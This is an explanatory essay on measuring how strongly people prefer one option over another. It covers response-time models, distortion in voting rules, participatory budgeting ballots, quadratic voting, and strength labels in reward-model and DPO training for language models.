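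Predictions from choices and response times were wrong in 6.3% of cases, compared with 7.5% for predictions from choices alone, or about half a mistake fewer per person in 40 predictions. Adding response times also made almost 90% of participants look more patient. About 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but only about 80% would have if the model were correct, so the model overstates how much people's response times vary.

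### When people have different preferences

Both methods estimate one set of values at a time, for a single person or for a group with shared preferences. In a follow-up paper, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (May 2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues proved that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference even if people disagree, remain anonymous and answer only one question each. Choices alone can't do this, as the example of the 60 and 40 renters shows.

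The method converts each answer into a number whose average is exactly v for a person with strength v. The number is positive for one option and negative for the other, and its size depends on the response time. With a threshold of 1, an answer after 0.25 time units counts as about 3, an answer after 0.5 units as about 1, and an answer after 1 unit as only 0.16. Averaging these numbers across people therefore gives an unbiased estimate of their average strength, however much people differ.

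The method estimates the threshold from how common very short times are, but it assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A cautious person with a strong preference may answer slowly, and that preference would then count too little. The formula also gives fast answers a lot of weight, so an accidental click after 0.1 units would count as much as nine answers after 0.5 units.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of data about waiting for money, this time with 13,793 choices by 98 people. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices, averaged the estimates, and checked whether anonymous answers could recover this average. Each estimate has two parts, the weight on money and the weight on delay, and can be drawn as an arrow. With 5,000 answers, the arrow estimated from choices and response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the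 average, while the arrow estimated from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. Adding response times therefore clearly improved an estimate that was already good. The improvement concerns only how people trade money against delay, because the test ignored the arrow's length, which represents the overall strength of preference.

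### Ranking comparisons by speed

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption about response times. It uses only their order within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. If the renter chooses the canal flat over the station flat in two seconds and over the park flat in six, the method treats the first preference as stronger, but not as three times as strong.

If s₁ is the estimated gap for the faster choice and s₂ the gap for the slower one, the model gives this order the probability

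e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. The probability is 0.49 when the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, and 0.22 when the gaps are swapped. Training adjusts the values to make the observed orders as likely as possible, so it favours values that get both the direction of each preference and the order of strengths right. A comparison with nothing to rank it against contributes only a factor like the second one, which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the method can combine answers with and without times.

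The first tests used simulated people who made 50 comparisons and differed in speed. *ResponseRank* needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The gain was smallest when the choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. In that test, the gain depended on grouping the answers. When the researchers ranked all the answers together and ignored differences in speed between people, accuracy fell to 69.9%, below the 76.3% reached without using response times.

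The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,000 pairs of AI responses. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The researchers used one of the four judgements per pair to train reward models, which predict how good people would find an AI system's output. They tried several signals of preference strength, tested the models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

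| Signal of strength | Score | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry baseline) | 52.6 | – |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement between the four people | 55.6 | +3.0 |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both did much worse than using no signal. A wrong order does harm because it trains the model to make some gaps larger than others for no good reason. The small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant.

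Agreement between people was the most helpful signal. With it, the model reached the baseline's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four judgements per pair, so the model still needed 2.8 times as many judgements as the baseline. The agreement score also gave clear preferences twice the weight of slight ones, so part of the gain may come from how strong people said their preferences were. Agreement is how often different people make the same choice. It works as a measure of strength if people agree more often about large differences, but it can also be high when everyone has the same slight preference.

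### Why response times failed on real annotations

The times recorded in MultiPref covered more than the choice. People had to read two responses, judge their helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, state how strong their preference was, and justify it. Someone with a clear preference may even have had more reasons to write down and so taken longer.

A rough calculation shows how easily time spent on other activities can hide differences in decision time. Suppose people decide four seconds faster when they have a strong preference, but the time they spend reading and answering extra questions has a standard deviation of 30 seconds. If we compare one strong and one weak preference, the response to the strong one will be faster only 54% of the time. If the standard deviation is only three seconds, this rises to 83%. Laboratory experiments with short decisions about money are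 much closer to the second case.

*ResponseRank* tried to correct for reading time and personal speed by comparing answers only if they came from the same person and concerned texts of similar length. This wasn't enough, because texts of the same length can differ in difficulty, and people speed up with practice, so an answer late in a session may be fast even if the preference is weak. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani mention that personal speed can also be corrected for by dividing each response time by the same person's time on a control question. This would help with people who are slow at everything, but not with texts that are slow to read.

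Software could instead time the main choice before asking any further questions. That would exclude the time people spend on justifications, but reading would remain a problem. A timer that starts when both texts appear includes reading time, while one that starts when people finish reading may miss the decision, because someone with a strong preference may have decided halfway through the second text.

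## What do group decisions lose when people only rank the options?

A group decision depends on how strongly people prefer each option, whereas someone choosing a flat for herself only needs to know which one she likes best. An option that slightly pleases most of the group may be terrible for the rest, and rankings don't show how strong those preferences are. Computer scientists have spent two decades working out how much a group can lose as a result, and how many extra questions would prevent that loss.

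### A majority that barely cares

Suppose 100 people vote on options A and B, and each person's values for the two add up to 1. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but the total values are

- A: 51 × 0.51 + 49 × 0 = 26.0
- B: 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 74.0

The losing option is worth 2.8 times as much to the group as the winner. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, gave this kind of loss a name and a definition. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

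total value of the best option / total value of the option that the rule picks,

where the rule sees only the rankings and the values can be anything consistent with them. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always pick the best option. With two options and values that add up to 1, majority voting has a distortion of 3. It comes close to this when barely half the voters prefer A and hardly care, while everyone else cares only about B.

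### How large can the loss get?

More options make the worst case much worse. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain why, using plurality voting, which elects the option with the most first-choice votes. With ten options, the winner is the favourite of at least a tenth of the voters. Each of them values it at 0.1 or more, since a favourite is worth at least as much as the average option. The winner's average value across all voters is therefore at least 0.01. No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most 100. With m options, the same argument gives a limit of m².

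No other deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same rankings, can do much better. Suppose eight of the ten options are each the favourite of an eighth of the voters, and the other two are each the second choice of half the voters. If the rule picks one of the eight favourites, the winner's supporters may value all ten options equally, at 0.1, and everyone else may value the winner at 0. The half of the voters with the other second choice may divide their value evenly between it and their favourite, which makes that second choice worth at least 20 times as much as the winner. Picking one of the two second choices can be just as bad.

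The Borda rule uses much more of the ranking than plurality does, because it gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, but its distortion is still infinite. Suppose half the voters rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. Borda elects B, but the voters may care only about their first choices, and then B is worth nothing to any of them.

Randomised rules have a smaller worst-case loss because they give more than one option a chance of winning. In the 51–49 vote, a coin toss produces an average total of 50, so the best option is only 1.5 times as good. For m options, Anshelevich and colleagues describe a rule that, half the time, picks an option with equal chances for all. Otherwise, each option's chance is proportional to its points, with 1 point for each first place, ½ for each second place, ⅓ for each third place and so on. This rule's distortion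 grows slightly faster than √m. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) reports that a later rule's distortion grows in proportion to √m, the slowest growth possible. Going from 10 options to 40 multiplies the worst-case loss by about 16 with the best deterministic rules, but only by about 2 with the best randomised ones.

All these limits depend on each voter's values adding up to 1. Without that assumption, a single voter on the losing side could care more than everyone else combined, so the distortion of deterministic rules has no limit. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that even randomised rules then have a distortion of at least order m. Rankings barely help, because picking an option at random already achieves order m by picking the best one with probability 1/m.

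### When preferences are distances

Another assumption gives much better guarantees. Suppose a town can build a library at site A or site B, 2 km apart, and residents want the shorter walk. Fifty residents live exactly halfway between the sites and vote for A, and 50 live next to B and vote for B. A rule based only on these tied votes may pick A, making residents walk 150 km in total instead of 50 km.

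The loss can't exceed this factor of 3 if at least half of the 100 residents prefer the winner, A. Anyone who prefers A must live at least 1 km from B, so the walks to B add up to at least 50 km. Building at A doesn't lengthen the walks of people who prefer it, and it adds at most 2 km for each of the others, or at most 100 km in total. The extra walking is therefore at most twice the total for B, which makes the total for A at most three times the total for B.

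Political scientists use the same idea for opinions, placing voters and candidates in a space where people prefer candidates whose views are closer to their own. The assumption is useful because it links a person's feelings about different options. Someone who prefers A to B can't be very close to B, and nobody can lose more from a switch between A and B than the distance between them.

| Assumption about values | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
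|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Order m |
| Each voter's values add up to 1 | Order m² | Order √m |
| Costs are distances | 3 | Between 2.113 and 2.125 |

The bound of 3 holds for any number of options. Plurality Veto is a simple rule that achieves it. Each option gets one point per first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has any, and the last option with points wins. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) introduced the randomised rule behind the 2.125. Such lotteries may spread the chances over many options, including some that most voters reject. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proved that a lottery between only two options can always guarantee a bound below 3, but the guaranteed improvement is extremely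 small unless many voters share a favourite. If half of them do, the bound is 7/3.

The last row of the table compares costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. If living next to the library is worth 3 units and each kilometre away from it subtracts 1, site A is worth 150 units and site B 250. The ratio is then 1.7 instead of 3, even though the distances are the same.

Voters could also mark where in their ranking a preference is strong. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies such ballots, a simple kind of graded comparison. If marking is voluntary, the worst case remains 3, because voters may leave out every mark. The worst case can be lower if everyone has to mark a preference as strong whenever one option is at most half as far away as the next. In the library example, only the people next to B would mark theirs,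 and the town would know to build there. But the gain can be small when there are many options. The formula proved in the paper implies that no deterministic rule can guarantee better than 2 with two options or 2.88 with ten.

### Why real votes may lose less

In the 51–49 vote, every member of the lukewarm majority picks A, the option they prefer. Real people make more mistakes when they care less, and this can help the group. If voters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 0.2, the 51 lukewarm voters pick A only 52% of the time, while the other 49 pick B 99% of the time. B then wins with about 73 of the 100 votes on average. A would win on average only if the noise scale were below about 0.005, a quarter of the lukewarm voters' preference strength.

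Alipour and Goyal (*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, 2026) show that noise changes which voting rules look good. When rankings are noisy reflections of people's values, Borda does well, and so does the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head votes. Plurality does worse because it ignores most of the ranking. But noise protects the group only if people who hardly care vote almost at random. If they reliably follow a party or a habit, their votes again look like those of people who care deeply.

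Election records can't settle how much value is lost in real votes when the ballots contain only rankings. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) describes a collection of about 3,000 real ranked-ballot elections in which two popular families of rules chose the same winner over 99% of the time. The choice between those rules therefore rarely matters, but both could fail to reflect the same minority's strong preferences.

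### Adding a few numerical questions

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, studied how much asking each voter for a few numbers can reduce the loss. In their simplest method, voters rank the options and say how much their first choice is worth to them, and the option with the highest total of these values wins. In the 51–49 vote, A's 51 supporters each report 0.51, for a total of about 26, and B's 49 supporters each report 1, for a total of 49, so B wins.

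Asking each voter one question, how much they value their favourite option, reduces the worst case from order m² to m, where m is the number of options. Let T be the sum of the answers. No option can be worth more than T in total, because nobody values anything above their favourite. The answers divide T among at most m options, so the option with the largest share, which wins, is worth at least T/m. The best option is therefore worth at most m times as much as the winner. This argument doesn't require each voter's values to add up to 1.

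With λ questions about each voter's top λ options, the limit is 1 + (m − 1)/λ. For ten options, that is 10 with one question, 4 with three and 2.8 with five.

When there are many options, a better method is to search each voter's ranking for the last option worth at least, say, a quarter of the favourite. Each question halves the part of the ranking that remains, so searching 1,000 options takes about ten questions. The method then treats every option ranked between the favourite and this option as if it were worth only as much as this option. With a number of questions proportional to log m, the distortion falls to order √m, which matches the best randomised rules. Repeating the search with several fractions takes about log² m questions and keeps the distortion below a constant, however many options there are. If each voter's values add up to 1, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this option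 at least twice as good as that one?" are enough. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that any deterministic method that keeps the distortion below a constant needs at least order log m questions per voter.

Numbers can also help when each person receives a different option, such as one flat per renter. *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, cites a method that asks each of n people only two questions and has distortion of order √n. The best deterministic method that uses only rankings has distortion of order n².

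### If the numbers are wrong

These methods tolerate moderate errors. Amanatidis and colleagues note that if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the limits worsen by only a constant factor. With one question per voter, errors of up to a factor of two in either direction multiply the worst case by at most 4. But the researchers who judged how many times more valuable one document was than another sometimes contradicted themselves by much larger factors.

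Random errors matter less in a large group. If each answer in the 51–49 vote has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100 = 2, which is far too small to overturn B's lead of 49 to 26. A bias that A's supporters share could still change the winner.

Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, studied voting rules that use predictions of how much each voter values each option, when those predictions may be completely wrong. Suppose every voter has a different favourite but the same second choice, and both are predicted to be worth 0.5 to each voter. The shared second choice is clearly best if the predictions are right, but worthless if people care only about their favourites. Whoever designs a deterministic rule must therefore decide how far to trust the predictions. The paper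 proves that, with m options, such a rule can achieve a distortion of order m when the predictions are right only if its distortion can reach order m³ when they are wrong. Ignoring the predictions gives order m² in both cases. For ten options, leaving out constants, the rule that trusts the predictions has a distortion of 10 if they are right and 1,000 if they are wrong, compared with 100 for the rule that ignores them.

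A randomised rule avoids most of this problem. For example, a coin toss can decide whether to use the numbers or the best method that uses only rankings. The average total is then at least half of what the better of the two would achieve.

### What happens when people try the formats?

In participatory budgeting, cities let residents vote on public spending and have to choose a ballot format. In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues compared several formats with more than 1,200 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers imagined being stranded on a desert island and voted on ten items, such as water and a pistol, each with a cost. Some divided 100 points among the items, and the researchers treated these points as the items' true values.

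Approving up to five items took 45 seconds on average, ranking all ten took about 70 and dividing the points took 96. A "knapsack" vote, in which people select items until they reach the budget, also took about 70 seconds. Ranking items by value for money took almost three minutes.

The researchers then used each format's votes to choose an affordable set of items. Approvals and value-for-money rankings produced sets within 0.5% of the highest possible total, while sets from ordinary rankings fell 8% short. Even the 8% loss is far below the theoretical worst cases, but the task was easy. The average points and costs that Benadè and colleagues report imply that the best affordable set is the seven cheapest items, which someone could have chosen without any votes. The workers also largely agreed with one another, so there was no minority with strong preferences that rankings would fail to record.

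Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, used projects from real cities instead. They randomly assigned just over 1,800 workers to one of six formats and one of four elections, each with 10 or 20 projects. Approvals were again the fastest format, value-for-money rankings were the slowest, and points were among the slower ones.

The two studies got different results on which format is most accurate and expressive. Benadè and colleagues checked whether votes matched the same person's points. Over half of the approval votes did, but rankings did badly, perhaps because a single swapped pair makes a ranking of ten items inconsistent. Fairstein and colleagues tested how well people recalled facts about the vote they had just cast. People who had ranked projects did best, and people who had divided points did worst. Workers in Benadè and colleagues'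 desert-island study thought ranking expressed their preferences best and approval was among the worst formats for doing so. In Fairstein and colleagues' later study, approval came first for expressiveness.

These opinions don't reliably indicate how much information a format collects. People in the later study found approvals significantly more expressive than dividing 100 points among projects, although the points contain strictly more information because they also show which projects a person would approve.

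How votes are combined may matter more than the ballot format. Most cities fund the projects with the most support until the money runs out. In Fairstein and colleagues' elections, the ballot format often changed which projects won under this method. It made little difference under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds projects that their supporters can jointly afford. This stability doesn't prove that the choices were good, because equal shares rarely funded expensive projects, and a method that favours cheap projects will tend to pick the same ones whatever the ballot format.

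Single comparisons can be much quicker than full rankings. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that voters in Boston took a median of 14 seconds to compare four pairs of projects on value for money. Approving four of ten projects took 61 seconds, and a knapsack vote took 70. But the voters had already seen the projects on the official ballot, and comparing all 45 pairs of the ten projects at this speed would take more than two and a half minutes. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) uses a poll that asks people both to allocate a budget and to make repeated paired comparisons.

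### Can we add up different people's strengths?

Adding up people's values assumes that one person's unit equals another's. Miscalibration is one obstacle, since people use scales differently. But even if someone reports her own preferences perfectly, her unit is arbitrary. Doubling all her values would double her influence on the total without changing her choices.

A common reply is to normalise everyone's values, or put them on the same scale. Benadè and colleagues defend giving each voter 100 points as a form of "one person, one vote". This stops anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it can hide real differences in how much people care, as standardising scores can.

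The choice of normalisation method can also decide the winner. In the 51–49 vote, where each person's values add up to 1, B wins by 74 to 26. Another common method gives each person's favourite a 1 and their least favourite a 0. The 51 lukewarm voters' values then become 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins by 51 to 49. With only two options, this method removes all information about how strongly people prefer one to the other.

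Still, a decision may not require exact comparisons between people. On the original values, B's supporters each prefer B by 1, and A's supporters each prefer A by 0.02. A would be the better choice only if one unit meant at least 48 times as much to A's supporters as to B's. Someone who doubts that two people's units are equal may still find it implausible that they differ by that much.

Verbal grades don't avoid the problem, because someone has to turn them into numbers. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examines a Danish website that recommends election candidates to voters by comparing their answers to political questions. The website scores "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as −1, and doubles the score for "strongly". The study finds that changing the spacing between these scores can change which party the website recommends. Suppose a voter strongly agrees with one statement and agrees with another.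 Party A agrees with both, while party B strongly agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. The voter is 1 point from A and 2 from B. If "strongly agree" counted as 4, she would be closer to B, 2 points away compared with 3 for A.

### Exaggeration and rising prices

People may also exaggerate to get their way. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that range voting, which elects the option with the highest total score, maximises total value only if voters are honest. If all of A's supporters in the 51–49 vote claim to value A at 1 and B at 0, A wins by 51 to 49, the same result as in a plain vote. At least 49 of the 51 would have to exaggerate for A to win here, but a few could be enough if the honest total scores were closer.

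One solution is a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a randomised rule of this kind that uses only rankings. With m options, its guaranteed share of the best total is proportional to 1/m^(3/4). Quadrupling the number of options therefore divides that share by about 2.8, compared with 2 for the best randomised rules that don't have to encourage honesty.

Another response is to give each voter a fixed budget of points. This limits her total influence, but it doesn't make her report her preferences honestly. With two options, she can put all 100 points on her favourite even if she cares very little. With several, her best strategy is to put all her points where they are most likely to affect the result. Flanigan and Volić report, however, that knapsack votes give voters no reason to lie and maximise total value in a theoretical model where the city can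 fund part of a project.

Quadratic voting makes each extra vote on the same issue more expensive. As *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains, one vote costs 1 coin and two votes cost 4, because the price is the square of the number of votes. Suppose a voter has 100 coins for two issues, cares about them with strengths of 3 and 4, and thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on either. She wants to maximise

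3v₁ + 4v₂, subject to v₁² + v₂² = 100.

Her best choice is 6 votes on the first issue and 8 on the second, which cost 36 and 64 coins. Her votes are then in the same ratio as the strengths of her preferences. If every vote cost 1 coin, she would put all 100 on the second issue, and it would look as if she didn't care about the first.

This works only if the coins have another use. In a single yes-or-no vote with free coins, everybody would spend all of them, and the result would be a plain majority vote. Selling votes for money solves this problem but gives more influence to people for whom money matters less. Groups can also get more votes for the same number of coins by splitting their spending. One person who spends 100 coins on an issue gets 10 votes, but two people who spend 50 each get 14 between them. A voter can therefore gain by opening a second account or by trading support with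 a friend.

Even so, people may like using points to show how strongly they prefer something. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) had students try ranking and cumulative voting, in which every vote for an option uses the same number of points. For how well each method expressed their preferences, they gave ranking 6.06 out of 10 and cumulative voting 7.63, and 75% preferred cumulative voting. The study had 27 respondents, but these figures fit 16 answers much better than 27, so some students probably skipped the questions. The study also didn't compare these methods with rating scales or quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option uses more points than the last. To find out whether quadratic voting measures strength of preference better than an ordinary rating scale, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two and test which answers better predict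 a costly choice, such as how much they donate to a cause.

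## Do AI systems trained on human preferences gain from strength labels?

When a group votes without saying how much each person cares, it may pick an option that is worse overall. An AI developer can have a similar problem even with only one judge. This is because a language model answers many thousands of different prompts, and training usually counts every comparison between two answers as one vote, however strong the preference.

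### How comparisons train a model

In the usual set-up, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A reward model gives each response a number, and training adjusts the model so that the chosen response gets a higher number than the rejected one. If Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, training minimises

loss = −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

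This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with σ(Δ) as the predicted chance of the choice that the person made. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high rewards. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It measures a response's reward by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began.

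Suppose people compare two versions of a text that differ only in that one corrects a spelling mistake, and then two versions of another text that differ only in that one corrects a dangerous drug-dosage error. Nearly everybody will pick the corrected version in both cases. The loss depends only on Δ, so if the model currently predicts the same Δ for both pairs, both comparisons change the model equally. If the model can't learn both corrections, nothing in the data favours the medical one.

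Such trade-offs do occur. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

### Same answers, different best model

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons of this kind. Suppose model A gives the right drug dose but leaves a spelling mistake in a letter, while model B gives the wrong dose but spells everything in the letter correctly. One developer runs a health service and values the correct dose at 100 and the correct spelling at 1. Another sells a proofreading tool and values the correct dose at 1 and the correct spelling at 5. The first should choose model A and the second model B.

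But both developers prefer the correct dose to the wrong one and the correct spelling to the mistake, so their comparisons are identical. Given identical data, a training method has to choose the same model for both developers, or pick at random with the same odds, so it can't be right for both every time. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers' answers would still match.

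The theorem assumes that people answer without error. When people do make errors, how often they choose one response over another can reveal how strongly they prefer it. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would choose each correction almost every time, and real datasets usually contain each pair only once. More fundamentally, how often people pick the better response depends on how easily they notice the difference, and a spelling mistake can be easier to notice than a wrong dose.

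### Which comparisons would settle it?

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If the health service's developer says that she prefers model A to model B, that answer is also ordinal, and it is enough to choose between the models. The claim that ordinal data are insufficient is therefore too broad. But comparing whole models is difficult, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots she prefers.

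Gambles could also supply the missing information, as they did for the three flats, but they would have to compare outcomes across the two prompts. If the developer is indifferent between correcting the spelling for sure and a 1% chance of correcting the dose, then correcting the dose is worth 100 times as much to her. Gambles between responses to a single prompt wouldn't be enough, because the two developers could agree on all of those and still weigh the prompts differently.

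The theorem also doesn't show how often training picks the wrong model. If one model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. The practical loss from using comparisons alone depends on how often one improvement comes at the expense of another, and on how much the improvements differ in importance.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They prove that this finds the best model if the answers are exact, cover every prompt and response, and are proportional to value. Real answers meet none of these conditions perfectly, so the proposal needs testing.

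### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 such judgements about chatbot conversations. The resulting dataset is called CardinalPrefs. The labellers earned about $15 an hour but never had to give up money for a better response, so the monetary judgements record only what they said they would pay. For other judgements, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

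The labellers estimated that naming a value took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison, but this was not measured. If they are right, a developer who asks for values would lose fewer than one in ten comparisons in the same amount of time, which would be a small loss in exchange for useful information about strength.

Whitfill and Slocum put the labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation. As with scores, this can also remove real differences in how much people care. The labellers' answers matched about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

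The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise when people judge a given pair, but it makes no assumption about how the true differences vary from one pair to another. The stated values could therefore have almost any distribution under the model. Whitfill and Slocum found that the values cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and they take this as evidence against the model, but this check is less informative than it seems.

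The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the responses to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO used the comparisons, while a variant called cardinal DPO used the stated values and fitted each predicted gap to the stated one. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO.

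The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Cardinal DPO counted as right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either choice counted as right when the labeller had no preference, which apparently happened in 12 cases. Without those, cardinal DPO was right in 32 cases and ordinary DPO in 4. This is good evidence that the stated values contained information the comparisons lacked. However, the same people gave the values and the final verdicts, and with only three prompts they could have remembered their values when giving the verdicts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

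In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labeller and supplied either the exact difference in reward between two responses or only which one was better. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that strength labels would be worthwhile even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many. That conclusion assumes noise-free labels, which no person can provide.

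In the third experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human data. The first five rows below show how often each trained model ranked the preferred response higher on held-out pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
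| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test judged by an AI model | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO didn't get more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on matters of style, which fits the theory. However, both models' accuracy was close to chance overall and below chance on the pairs that the AI judge rated important.

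Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the win rates correspond to about 19 and 30 wins. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the loosest of three values, accuracy was 50% for ordinary DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO. At the tightest, it was 34% for both. Cardinal DPO never scored below ordinary DPO on the overall or weighted measures, but the setting often affected results more than the type of label did.

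The comparison also changed two things at once, because cardinal DPO uses both different labels and a different loss function. Training a third model to make every gap equal the same fixed number would have separated the two effects.

### Four ways to use a strength label

A developer who has strength labels must decide how they should enter the loss. Let m be the label, for instance 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". There are four common choices:

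- margin: −log σ(Δ − m), which asks for a larger gap when the preference is stronger
- weight: −m log σ(Δ), which counts a strong preference several times
- regression target: (Δ − m)², which asks for a gap of exactly m
- soft probability: −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), which asks the model to predict that the chosen response wins with probability p

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes both margins and soft probabilities. The soft probability p could be the share of people who chose the response, or a number assigned to a grade. Below, I set p to σ(m), so "slightly better" becomes 73% and "much better" becomes 95%.

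The methods have different effects when the label and the model disagree. The table shows how strongly one answer pushes the model to widen the gap in favour of the chosen response. A negative number means the answer pushes the model to narrow the gap. The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because a developer can scale any loss up or down.

| Method | Predicted gap 1, label 3 | Predicted gap 3, label 1 | Predicted gap −3, label 3 |
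|---|---|---|---|
| No strength label | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 0.05 | 2.86 |
| Regression target | 4 | −4 | 12 |
| Soft probability | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.91 |

If the person exaggerates and the correct gap was 1, a margin or a weight roughly triples the push from that answer, and a regression target pulls the gap to 3. The last column shows what happens if the person clicked on the wrong response. A margin hardly makes this worse, because the push from the plain loss is already close to its maximum. A weight triples that push. With a regression target, the push has no upper limit, so one absurd label can outweigh many sensible ones.

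As the middle column shows, only a regression target or a soft probability corrects a model that overestimates a slight preference. Training with a margin or a weight pushes the model to widen the gap between the two scores further, even when the label is "slightly better".

Weights still address the problem of the spelling mistake quite directly, because they make the model favour the medical correction when it can't learn both. They don't require the model to predict a larger gap, since giving every comparison of a pair the same weight doesn't change the gap that best fits those comparisons. Weighting works best if people rarely get the direction wrong when they report a strong preference, which is plausible because people tend to agree more about large differences.

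Reward models can overfit to strong preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength with reward models instead of asking people, then trained a reward model on the strongest 10% of preferences. The model's loss on the training data fell quickly while its loss on new data rose, a sign that it was memorising examples. Combining soft probabilities with margins worked particularly well on these preferences.

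All four methods need numbers for the grades, and developers choose them by hand. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme from the INF-ORM dataset in which "slightly better" counts as 1, "better" as 3 and "much better" as 10. Under that scheme, "much better" has ten times the weight of "slightly better", compared with three times if the grades count as 1, 2 and 3, and the labellers specified neither ratio.

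*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes estimating the boundaries between grades from the data, as the ordered-response models for graded comparisons do, rather than setting them arbitrarily. However, a single set of boundaries for all labellers would not correct miscalibration.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons with strength labels for its Llama 2 models (*Llama 2*, 2023). For each comparison, labellers also chose one of four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers turned these grades into margins and tested two versions, one with small margins from 0 to 1 and one with large margins from 0 to 3.

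| Margin | "Significantly better" pairs | "Negligibly better" or unsure pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was half a percentage point overall and about one and a half points on the clearest pairs. Margins also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, and the researchers warned that later stages of training can be sensitive to such a shift.

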